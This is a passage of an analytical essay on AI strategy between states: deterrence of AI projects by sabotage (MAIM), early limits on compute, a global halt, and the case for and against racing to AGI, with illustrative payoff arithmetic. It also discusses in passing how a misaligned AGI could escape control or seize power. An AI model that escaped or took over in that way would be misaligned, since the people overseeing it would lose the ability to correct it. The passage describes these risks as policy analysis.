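Jackson expects accidents to be a permanent feature of a world full of AI. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with little slack, failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and that safety devices can't prevent all of them. AI agents, which take actions on their own, make such systems faster and more connected. Jackson cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

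The value of AI to a country is its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social upheaval. Jackson, borrowing an image from Ding, compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and putting it to use to the marathon that follows. The country that develops it first can start using it early, but may also be left with serious problems from the rush and make the damaging mistakes that others learn from.

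In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up starts late but loses 5 per cent less to accidents. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner loses 95 of that to accidents, the winner keeps 5. A runner-up that starts two years later loses 90.25 a year and keeps 9.75, so its total net benefit catches up with the winner's a little over four years after the winner started. If the winner loses only 50 a year, however, a runner-up with the same 5 per cent advantage takes 42 years to catch up. As Jackson also concludes from his scenarios, small differences in resilience matter a great deal when accidents cancel nearly all the benefits, and much less when AI goes well.

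If he is right, a government that loses the sprint has less to fear, and less reason to attack the leader before it finishes. In his account, the runner-up eventually gets the same technology and benefits, but a state with a strategic monopoly could prevent this, so the marathon might never take place. Governments have not adopted his view. He finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's AI+ initiative treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage, though both discuss the risks.

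### Can a state ride out a decisive advantage?

Resilience helps only if the defender can use the time it gains. If a rival's recursion ran at ten times the normal pace, a countermeasure that took a year to build might protect against a weapon the rival no longer needed. *Analytical Evaluation Report* identifies this as the central weakness of Rideout, because a state that survives the first months might only have postponed its defeat.

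Nuclear weapons may not protect a state that falls behind in AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, argues that a nuclear arsenal mostly gives its owner time to build a more secure one. It argues that a state without a comparable AI industry could not do this fast enough and would eventually lose its independence.

Mazarr replies that such a leap is unlikely. The rival's factories would also need time to produce what its AI had designed, so ten years of research would not put ten years' worth of new weapons in the field. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon goes further and argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could answer with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a much richer and better-armed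 state could not then safely invade a nuclear power.

These replies suggest that resilience is worthwhile, because it would help a state in a slow transition and give it more time in a fast one, but they do not show that it would be enough. That depends on whether the leading state could turn better AI into usable weapons faster than others could adapt, and Mazarr's forecast does not rule this out.

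A loss of control is even harder to withstand. Spare data centres and better emergency services would help against an AI accident on the scale of a large cyberattack, but not much if another country built a superintelligence that turned against everyone. People who think this is the likely outcome see little value in a strategy that takes no position on how fast AI should advance.

### Moving the red line back

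Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed using military force to enforce limits on AI two years before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In a 2023 article for TIME magazine, he called for an international agreement to stop the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that he wanted the agreement's members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it broke the moratorium.

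Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM both allow for attacks on data centres, but for different purposes. Under his proposal, an attack would enforce a ban that the members also accept for themselves, while under MAIM it could be one rival's response to another, without any agreement between them. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the March 2025 paper, noted that Yudkowsky's article did not describe an escalation ladder or explain how governments would track chips, detect violations or make up for the benefits they were giving up.

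In *Refining MAIM*, written for MIRI, David Abecassis accepts that states can't be expected to tolerate unrestricted AI development, but he thinks Hendrycks and colleagues have put the red line in the wrong place. He tests a ban on intelligence recursion against conditions for deterrence taken largely from Mazarr's earlier work, and finds that the ban fails mainly because rivals could not reliably tell when someone had broken it.

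Abecassis also objects that the start of a recursion is about the last point at which anyone could respond. A company might quickly go from using AI to write ordinary software to using it to design better AI, and the result might soon be a weapon. Developers could also approach a recursion in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack.

Setting the limit slightly earlier, at AI models that are *capable* of automated research, does not help enough. A model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't predict precisely how capable their next model will be, and they often make a model considerably more capable after its main training. So they can't tell exactly when a model will become dangerous, and a foreign intelligence service would find it even harder to tell.

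Abecassis therefore proposes setting the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. Governments would then try to prevent advanced AI development altogether, instead of stopping it at the last moment. They would need to watch chip factories and data centres, which are easier to find than a change in how a company uses its software. A violator would also need time to produce the chips, install them and train a model, so other states could try diplomacy and economic pressure before anyone considered force.

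A drawback of an earlier limit is that states would have to forbid many things that are harmless in themselves. A chip factory can supply hospitals and universities as well as a project to build superintelligence. Abecassis acknowledges that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### An off switch and a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, his colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) describe this idea as one of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They judge all four on the expectation that a superintelligence built soon would be unsafe by default.

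Barnett and Scher prefer a scenario in which governments first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it when they decide to. Governments would probably need to track specialised chips, secure AI models against theft and plan for emergencies. At some point they would use the switch to begin a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, and keep it in place until researchers could justify confidence that continuing was safe. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades.

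Their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario resembles MAIM, and they worry that it would last only as long as states could see and reach one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. Those conditions may hold while the best models need many thousands of advanced chips, but a cheaper training method could end them. They therefore ask how states could move from threats to an agreement, for example by sharing the benefits of AI or promising not to attack.

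The other two scenarios are a US National Project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide, and a "Light-Touch" world, in which private companies continue developing AI with little government interference. Barnett and Scher rate all four scenarios on the risks they consider most important. "Bad lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

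| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Two researchers who already favour a halt made these ratings, and they assumed that each scenario is achievable. Their low rating for the risk of war under a halt is the most doubtful. If governments enforced the halt by attacking countries that refused to join, as Yudkowsky proposed, the risk would depend on how many countries refused and how well armed they were.

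### The price of stopping early

An early limit gives up benefits that are fairly easy to imagine, such as new medicines and faster economic growth, to avoid a disaster that many people consider unlikely. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the disadvantages of a halt, but argue that the world would still get them later, from a field that had learned to build AI safely, whereas extinction would be permanent. This argument is strong for a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five. A government that puts it at one in a thousand would see decades of delay as a great loss, including the deaths of people whom new medicines could have saved.

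An Off Switch asks less of governments than a Halt. Governments that disagree about the danger could still agree to build the switch while continuing to develop AI. Barnett and Scher think that people who aren't worried about losing control of AI would also find it useful against terrorism and other threats. But this postpones the hardest decision, because someone would still have to recognise the right moment to stop. If governments waited for clear signs of danger, they would face the same difficulty that led Abecassis to reject a late red line.

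An early limit also needs enforcement, and the threat behind it may be hard to believe. Rivals can see a new chip factory more easily than an intelligence recursion, but a government has a much weaker reason to fight over a factory. The danger would be years away, and the factory's owner could truthfully say that most of its chips were going to ordinary customers. Abecassis notes that governments have so far used little besides export controls to hold back one another's AI, and he leaves open what would make them threaten more. He suggests combining threats with rewards, such as a share in the benefits of AI. That would help more with a state that mainly wants to get rich than with one that expects its rivals to cheat.

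The limit would also have to tighten over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed to build a dangerous system halved every year, a limit set at one-eighth of today's requirement would stop working after three years. Governments would then have to forbid smaller collections of chips, which are more numerous, easier to hide and more likely to belong to someone with a harmless purpose.

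An early limit conflicts with resilience over where governments keep their AI chips. Mazarr would have governments hide and disperse their AI facilities so that no single attack could destroy them all. Inspectors of a future moratorium would want the chips in a few known places where they could count them. A government could still strengthen its hospitals, power grid and cyber defences without hindering inspections. But after five years of scattering its chips among secret sites, it would find it much harder to prove that it had stopped using them.

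## The case for keeping the lead, with force in reserve

A threat of sabotage and an early limit on compute would both stop the leading state from using its lead. A government has an obvious reason to object to both if it believes that it can win and that it would use the victory better than its rivals would.

Wildeford and Delaney object that, from the American point of view, accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They also expect domestic politics to get in the way, since a president who negotiated under a Chinese threat could appear to be giving in to blackmail.

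### Why a state would want to win

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes four assumptions to supporters of racing: that building AGI soon is feasible, that a state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will have a decisive advantage, that other countries' security and prosperity will then depend on which state has that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or is likely to start.

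A state can accept all four assumptions without thinking itself morally better than its rivals, as long as it does not want to be dominated by them. A strategist in Beijing could accept them and conclude that China should win. Most supporters of keeping the lead also claim that their side is morally better. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". By 2025 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who would profit from a race, had both said that a more democratic world depended on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states did.

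A lead might also protect its holder from a hostile AI. The defence-policy talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* lists possible dangers, including new biological weapons that an AI designs in minutes and overnight drone attacks on a country's leaders. Unlike nuclear weapons, AGI needs no enrichment plants and leaves no radiation to detect. The computing power, electricity and expertise it needs already exist in dozens of facilities around the world. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University Press, likewise argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain AGI. If governments can't keep AGI out of hostile hands, having a better one looks like the safest defence. The talk gives little idea, though, of how likely the dangers it lists are.

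The third benefit is time. A state that is two years ahead can spend eighteen months testing its AI before taking the next dangerous step and still be six months ahead. A state with a lead of one month can't do this. Supporters therefore argue that slowing down is safest for a state in the lead. They add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and that advanced AI could do some of the safety research itself.

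### A hidden, hardened national project

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan-style programme, the best-known official plan for winning the AI race. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 also called winning the race imperative, but it did not propose a single national project.

A national project could pool chips and researchers under military-grade security. It would also give rivals one obvious target, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage. Supporters of a lead therefore need a way to protect the project.

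This would be slow work. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) warn that a project built from today's components could contain Chinese devices for spying or sabotage deep inside its data centres. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. Software is no better protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would not get them to four or five.

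Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States would protect its AI projects, make it hard for China to judge how advanced they are or where to strike, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against sabotage. The threat has some precedent. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

In the inequality *pB* − *C* > *V*, hardening lowers a rival's *p* and the threat of retaliation raises its *C*. The frightened state in the earlier example values peace at −50 and a successful attack at 100. If hardening cuts *p* to 0.3, the state prefers peace only if its costs exceed 80. Its costs were already 40, so the threat has to add more than 40. If the state thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will carry out the threat, the retaliation itself has to cost it more than 80.

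Secrecy lowers *p* too, because a rival that can't find the project can't attack it. But it may also lower *V*, because a government that can't see how far its rival has got may assume the worst and become harder to deter. Retaliation also requires the leader to know who attacked, and Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, since AI could imitate another country's coding style.

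The threat does little to prevent theft either. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. To deter this, the United States would have to threaten massive retaliation for spying, and few governments would believe it. The threat would also have to work on more than one rival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

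Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM would be without strong coordination about red lines and escalation. This modest defence leaves open whether the strategy would be riskier than MAIM with such coordination, or than Mazarr's mix of resilience and restraint.

### If China leads: *Superpowers and AGI*

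A state that relies on its lead must also decide what to do if that lead disappears. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, addresses this question among others in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August. CNAS (2025) says in a standing notice that it takes no institutional positions, so the recommendations are Stokes's own.

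Stokes doesn't predict AGI. He supposes that it is imminent or already exists and asks how it could change the balance of power between the United States and China. He describes five ways:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

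In his view, none of these would automatically make the first country to build AGI dominant. That country would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a reasonable cost, and it might sometimes fail. He therefore rejects the assumption that makes the race seem most urgent, which makes him a cautious ally of those who want to keep the lead.

His options for a state that has fallen behind are less cautious. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that such a state could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The final option is to attack with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, also quotes his warning that bombing would cross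 a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

Stokes recommends nine measures, and bombing is not among them. Two concern a Chinese lead: the United States should run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The others include tracking progress towards AGI, keeping American technology out of China's AI development, opening diplomatic channels with Beijing and cushioning AGI's effects on society.

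TechRadar's headline therefore misrepresents him. So does an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), which turns the option into a "recommendation". *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) is more accurate, saying that Stokes wants the United States to prepare drills for measures up to strikes. A serious exercise on how to stop China would probably have to consider strikes. At an online event in September, Stokes also said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He wants the government to be ready to make the decision, which is more than an academic exercise but far short of urging an attack.

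Wilkins and TechRadar both assume that the United States is the lagging state. But the passage Wilkins quotes refers only to a "laggard state" and a "leading state", so China would have the same options if the United States led.

### The Chinese response

The Chinese press took the report as a threat. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". It noted that a co-founder of CNAS later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific, and warned that extreme ideas could become official policy in the same way. The editorial begins by accusing Stokes of discussing strikes, which he did, but soon treats him as having advocated them. 观察者网 (2026), a news site known in English as Guancha, reported that critics called the idea extremely reckless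 and said it pushed technological competition towards a shooting war.

These are press reactions, and neither commits the Chinese government to a particular response. Other Chinese voices have been more conciliatory. In a February 2025 article cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together. Global Times also called for open international cooperation on AI. Still, its editorial shows how hard it would be to hold force quietly in reserve, since the state newspaper took a think tank's mere description of the option as a sign of where American policy was heading.

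### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interests, even if that state is likely to win. They name five kinds of catastrophe, meaning events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. A misaligned AGI could seize power, or a malicious group could misuse an obedient one. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions could cause society to collapse, and competition could lead people to hand over control to AI bit by bit. Solving the technical problem of alignment, so that AI does what its makers intend, would remove only the first of these dangers. Preventing the others also requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take longer to build than a race allows.

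They also dispute that racing helps safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a developer is under too much pressure to stop when a system fails them. The two-year lead in the earlier example improves safety only if the leader is willing to slow down and use the time for safety work, and a government that has just won a race by putting speed first may not be.

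Winning the race may also bring less advantage than the competitors expect. Rivals could steal or sabotage the leader's models, and a small lead might not be decisive. An intelligence recursion could widen the gap, but it would also raise the risk that nobody controls the result, in which case no state would have the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in a series of payoffs to one state. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

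| Outcome | Racers' view | Counting the risks | Doubting the prize | Adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the racers' view, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Counting the risks doesn't change this, since 1 is still better than 0. Even when the prize shrinks, a state never does worse by racing. Only the last step, which adds the benefits of cooperation, gives it a positive reason to hold back, and then only if it expects its rival to hold back too. On these figures, it should race if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race.

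The argument therefore depends heavily on cooperation, unless the risks are worse than the table allows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that the risks might be worse, because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If both states scored below 0 when they raced, each would do better to hold back even if the other raced.

Advocates of racing reply that the rival will race anyway. They argue that most of the danger would then exist whatever the United States did, and that American racing would add only a little more while greatly reducing the chance of a Chinese victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They answer that no government is certain to race and that an American sprint could provoke a Chinese one, which they also argue in their later paper with Rendall. In 2025 they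 saw little sign of a race between governments, because state investment in the most advanced AI was fairly low, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many of their best models.

That evidence is now dated. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement. Stokes is less sure about China. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, he finds, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He also thinks the prospects for diplomacy improved after the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026. China may well be competing hard in AI without making it an overriding goal to reach AGI first, and an American sprint could do the most harm in that situation.

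Others think less is at stake. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that even a Chinese pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. An earlier CNAS (2025) commentary recommended humility about both a Manhattan Project for AGI and military pre-emption, since nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

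A government could also try to keep its lead by slowing its rival down. Stokes, for example, advises keeping American technology out of China's AI development. Slowing China would not take time away from American safety researchers, so it avoids one of the main objections to a sprint. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count holding competitors back as part of racing, and Beijing would have reason to see it that way too.

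## Does the logic of nuclear deterrence carry over to AI projects?

MAIM owes some of its appeal to its resemblance to MAD, in which fear of retaliation is credited with keeping two hostile superpowers from attacking each other for forty years. But MAIM would use the threat of sabotage for a different purpose, to try to keep states from racing to superintelligence, and some of what made nuclear deterrence work has no counterpart in AI.

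### Stopping a weapon's use and stopping its construction

MAD discourages a government from using weapons it already has, while MAIM discourages it from building AI that could give it dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of warheads without being attacked for it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, MAIM mirrors MAD, with fear of sabotage preventing a bid for dominance as fear of retaliation prevents a first strike. The timing differs, though, because retaliation comes after a launch, while sabotage has to come before the AI does harm.

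In one way this makes MAIM's threat easier to believe. A president whose country has been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the attacker's, and Cold War strategists worried about whether anyone would expect him to retaliate. Sabotaging a rival's AI project stops or at least slows it, so a government can still benefit from carrying out its threat after deterrence has failed.

Timing also works against MAIM. A hidden submarine can retaliate next year as well as it can today, but a threat to sabotage a project lasts only until the project succeeds. If success brings a decisive advantage, nobody can punish the owner afterwards. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a similar problem in a game-theoretic model. Until AGI arrives, two rival states choose in each period whether to comply with an arrangement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. As they come to believe that AGI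 is close, they see less time left in which to punish cheating, so the prospect of punishment deters them less. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but they seem reasonable, which suggests that MAIM's threat would also weaken as AGI approaches.

MAIM is also harder to comply with than MAD. A nuclear power complies with MAD by doing nothing. Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, so a government has to restrain them to comply with MAIM. David Abecassis, in MIRI's critique of MAIM, suggests that officials may let companies continue because they fear that interfering would ruin their country's chance of winning. A country could then cross a rival's red line without its government deciding to seek dominance.

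A closer nuclear parallel is the effort to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Wildeford and Delaney point out in a footnote that, for countries other than the officially recognised nuclear powers, building a nuclear weapon is itself the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and prefer their comparison with Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them. The precedent shows that states will sometimes attack a weapons programme that frightens them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would attack one belonging to a nuclear power.

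### Ten conditions

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, and Abecassis lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat must meet. Several overlap, so the two lists contain ten distinct items.

| Condition | Listed by | Critics' verdict on MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line that a state has to cross to do the harm | Both | Fails |
| Violations that rivals can see | Both | Fails |
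| A clear culprit after an attack | Wildeford and Delaney | Fails |
| Forces that can strike back after a first strike | Wildeford and Delaney | Open |
| A threatened attack that would work | Both | Open |
| A government willing to carry it out | MIRI | Open |
| A penalty that outweighs the prize | MIRI | Fails if sabotage only causes delay |
| A technology that stays under control | Wildeford and Delaney | Open |
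| Mutual understanding of the threat | Wildeford and Delaney | Fails so far |
| Leaders who respond to costs and benefits | MIRI | Open, with some points in its favour |

The critics don't think MAIM clearly meets any of the ten. Abecassis's main complaint is still about the red line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges.

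Developers could lose control of an advanced AI system, which, unlike a stored warhead, could then cause a disaster even if nobody attacked. This weakens the case for deterrence less than it might seem, because the same danger gives a government its own reason to avoid a reckless project. In RAND's model, the prospect of sharing in a catastrophe it causes is enough to partly deter a state. Deterring a state from cheating to reach AGI first still requires detection.

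Mutual understanding could come with time. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) assigns a probability of about 70 per cent to a premise that depends on Chinese leaders becoming more aware of what superintelligence could do. The angry Chinese reaction to Stokes's report in 2026 shows that the idea of attacking data centres has at least reached commentators there. They called it terrorism, but a threat can deter people who think it outrageous if they believe it will be carried out.

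### Which objections survive the reply

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that Wildeford and Delaney were judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argued that a state sabotaging an AI project does not need forces that can survive an attack, because it is not responding to one, and that no one has to identify the saboteur. They also noted that MAD itself has lasted even though events have strained several of its assumptions.

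MAIM doesn't require a country's AI project to survive a first strike, as a defender of MAIM argued in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article. The two critics seem to picture one country's AI attacking another country, whose AI then hits back, but MAIM is about sabotaging the AI projects themselves. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre, China could still attack an American one, because its missiles and hackers would be somewhere else. A saboteur does need a way into the project at the right moment, and could lose it if the project's own AI became good enough at cyber defence to keep intruders out.

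The reply about attribution is also mostly right, and Hendrycks and Khoja could have taken it further. A saboteur who can stay anonymous has less to fear from retaliation, so poor attribution makes sabotage more tempting and the threat of it more believable. That strengthens the deterrent, but poor attribution also makes a war by mistake more likely. If someone ruined the largest AI project in the United States, Washington might suspect China, Russia or a disgruntled employee, and it might punish the wrong one.

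Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about credibility survive, however, because the target can still deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

Most of Abecassis's objections still apply even if MAIM differs from MAD, because he took his conditions from general work on deterrence, not from a description of MAD. Any deterrent threat needs a target that can tell what will trigger it, a state able and willing to carry it out, and a penalty that matters to the target. Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of the objections separately, for instance by denying that red lines have to be precise. MAD lasted even though its assumptions were strained, which suggests that deterrence can tolerate some weakness, but this doesn't show how many of the ten conditions it can do without.

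### How likely would sabotage have to be?

Some arithmetic makes the condition about the penalty clearer. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that reaching superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, that a sabotaged project costs it 10, and that holding back is worth 0. Unlike *C* in the earlier inequality, the cost of 10 falls on the state only if its project fails. If *q* is the chance that rivals stop the project, racing is worth, on average,

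100(1 − *q*) − 10*q*.

This falls below 0 only if *q* is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. More generally, if holding back is worth *V* and failure costs *F*, the threat deters the state when

*q* > (100 − *V*) / (100 + *F*).

| Value of holding back | Cost of failure | Chance of being stopped must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 30 | 10 | 64% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| −10 | 10 | 100% |
| −50 | 10 | No chance is high enough |

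Very few covert operations are 91 per cent reliable. If the state can rebuild and try again, its rivals need a 91 per cent chance of stopping all its attempts. If they had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, at least one of three attempts would get through about half the time.

Making restraint more attractive greatly lowers the chance of sabotage needed to deter a state. When holding back is worth 30, perhaps because the state gets a share of the benefits of AI or trusts its rival a little more, the required chance falls to 64 per cent. The last row shows the opposite case, a state that expects restraint to end in its subjection. It would lose 10 on a ruined project but 50 by holding back, so even certain sabotage would not deter it.

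Fear of losing control also lowers how often sabotage must work to deter a government. Suppose a successful project has a one in five chance of escaping its makers' control, with a loss of 200 if it does. Success is then worth 40 on average, and with the other numbers from the first row, sabotage needs to work 80 per cent of the time. A government that ignored this danger would be harder to deter.

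Leaders don't always choose the option with the best average outcome. In the first row, the project is worth 12 on average even though it has an 80 per cent chance of being stopped. Abecassis thinks a cautious government might refuse such a gamble, especially if failure meant losing a huge investment or starting a crisis, and he counts this in MAIM's favour. He also warns that fear, ambition or domestic politics could push leaders to take risks they would normally avoid.

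### Is stopping as costly as being stopped?

The fourth row of the table, where holding back is worth −10, corresponds to the RAND objection that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which RAND published on 13 March, about a week after the MAIM proposal. If both outcomes are worth −10, even certain sabotage would only leave the state indifferent between holding back and going ahead.

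Part of Hendrycks and Khoja's answer was that a defiant state has to pay to protect its project. Suppose this protection costs 20 whether or not the project is stopped. The chance of stopping the project needed to deter the state then falls from 100 to 82 per cent. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work. If it cut the chance of being stopped from 90 to 60 per cent, it would be worth the cost and the state would go ahead. The answer holds only if protection is expensive and not very effective, which Hendrycks and Khoja believe is true of AI projects at present.

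A better answer, which they only hint at, is that a state can comply without giving up its AI programme if the red line is an intelligence recursion. Rehman and colleagues assume that it must give up the programme, but it could keep its data centres, researchers and income from ordinary AI, and give up only the most dangerous way of using them. A state that insists on a recursion and is attacked may lose all of these, so it stands to lose much less by stopping. The objection has more force against a broad halt or an early limit on compute, because the state would give up much more.

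Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercive act is the bid for total dominance. Both descriptions could be accurate, since states often make coercive threats in their own defence. Deterrence depends on how the target sees the threat. A government that sees it as blackmail may find it humiliating to comply. Holding back would then be worth less to that government, so sabotage would need a higher chance of success to deter it.

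### Why denial may turn into punishment

If rivals can't make sabotage reliable enough, they can try to increase what the state loses if its project fails. In the third row of the table, the state loses 100 instead of 10, and an even chance of stopping the project is just about enough to deter it. But the loss needed rises steeply as sabotage becomes less reliable. It is 300 if rivals have only a one in four chance of stopping the project, and 900 if they have a one in ten chance.

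Wrecking the project itself can't do that much harm. Rivals would have to threaten things outside it, such as the country's power grid, trade or armed forces, which is deterrence by punishment. Abecassis expects MAIM to move towards punishment if sabotage only delays projects. He notes that the top rung of the escalation ladder, broader hostilities, already goes beyond denial into punishment.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that threatening to maim a rival's AI project gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state needs the inspections to know whether its rival has done anything that would justify the attack. The state might have to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI just to get inspectors in.

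Bigger threats are also harder to believe. A government that attacked a nuclear power's electricity grid would expect terrible retaliation, and its rival would know this. If the rival sees a one in three chance that the government would carry out a punishment worth 300 units of harm, the expected punishment is only 100 units. Threatening a harsher punishment may make the threat less believable, and the lower credibility can cancel out the added severity.

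Rewards are a safer way to close the gap. If sabotage has an even chance of working, failure has to bring a loss of 100 when holding back is worth 0, but only 40 when holding back is worth 30. The formula doesn't show how to make holding back worth 30 to a suspicious government, but it suggests that MAIM needs some of the reassurance that Mazarr recommends as an alternative to it.

### Would the standoff settle down?

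MAD is stable partly because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. MAIM can have such an equilibrium too. If the chance of being stopped is above the figure in the table, and both states would carry out their threats, neither gains by racing while the other holds back. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in claiming that MAIM has no such equilibrium and is therefore a "demonstrably false concept". Its warning about miscalculation is stronger, because no government would know the chance of being stopped.

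Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, which is not the outcome MAIM's supporters want. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the competition worse. Abecassis has seen a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects while both went on developing AI. The pattern was stable, but the sabotage slowed the projects without deterring either team.

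Root finds more room for cooperation once he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. If those dangers are severe enough, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth compares the race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both crash, which in an AI race could mean extinction. In Chicken, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a driver who is sure that the other won't swerve does best to swerve.

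Kluth takes this comparison from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match on purpose, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Under MAIM, a state would only have to convince its rival that sabotage might start a fight neither could control, not that it would choose war over an AI project. Such a threat is easier to believe than Wildeford and Delaney allow, but only because sabotage really could start such a fight.

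## Would an AI lead be decisive?

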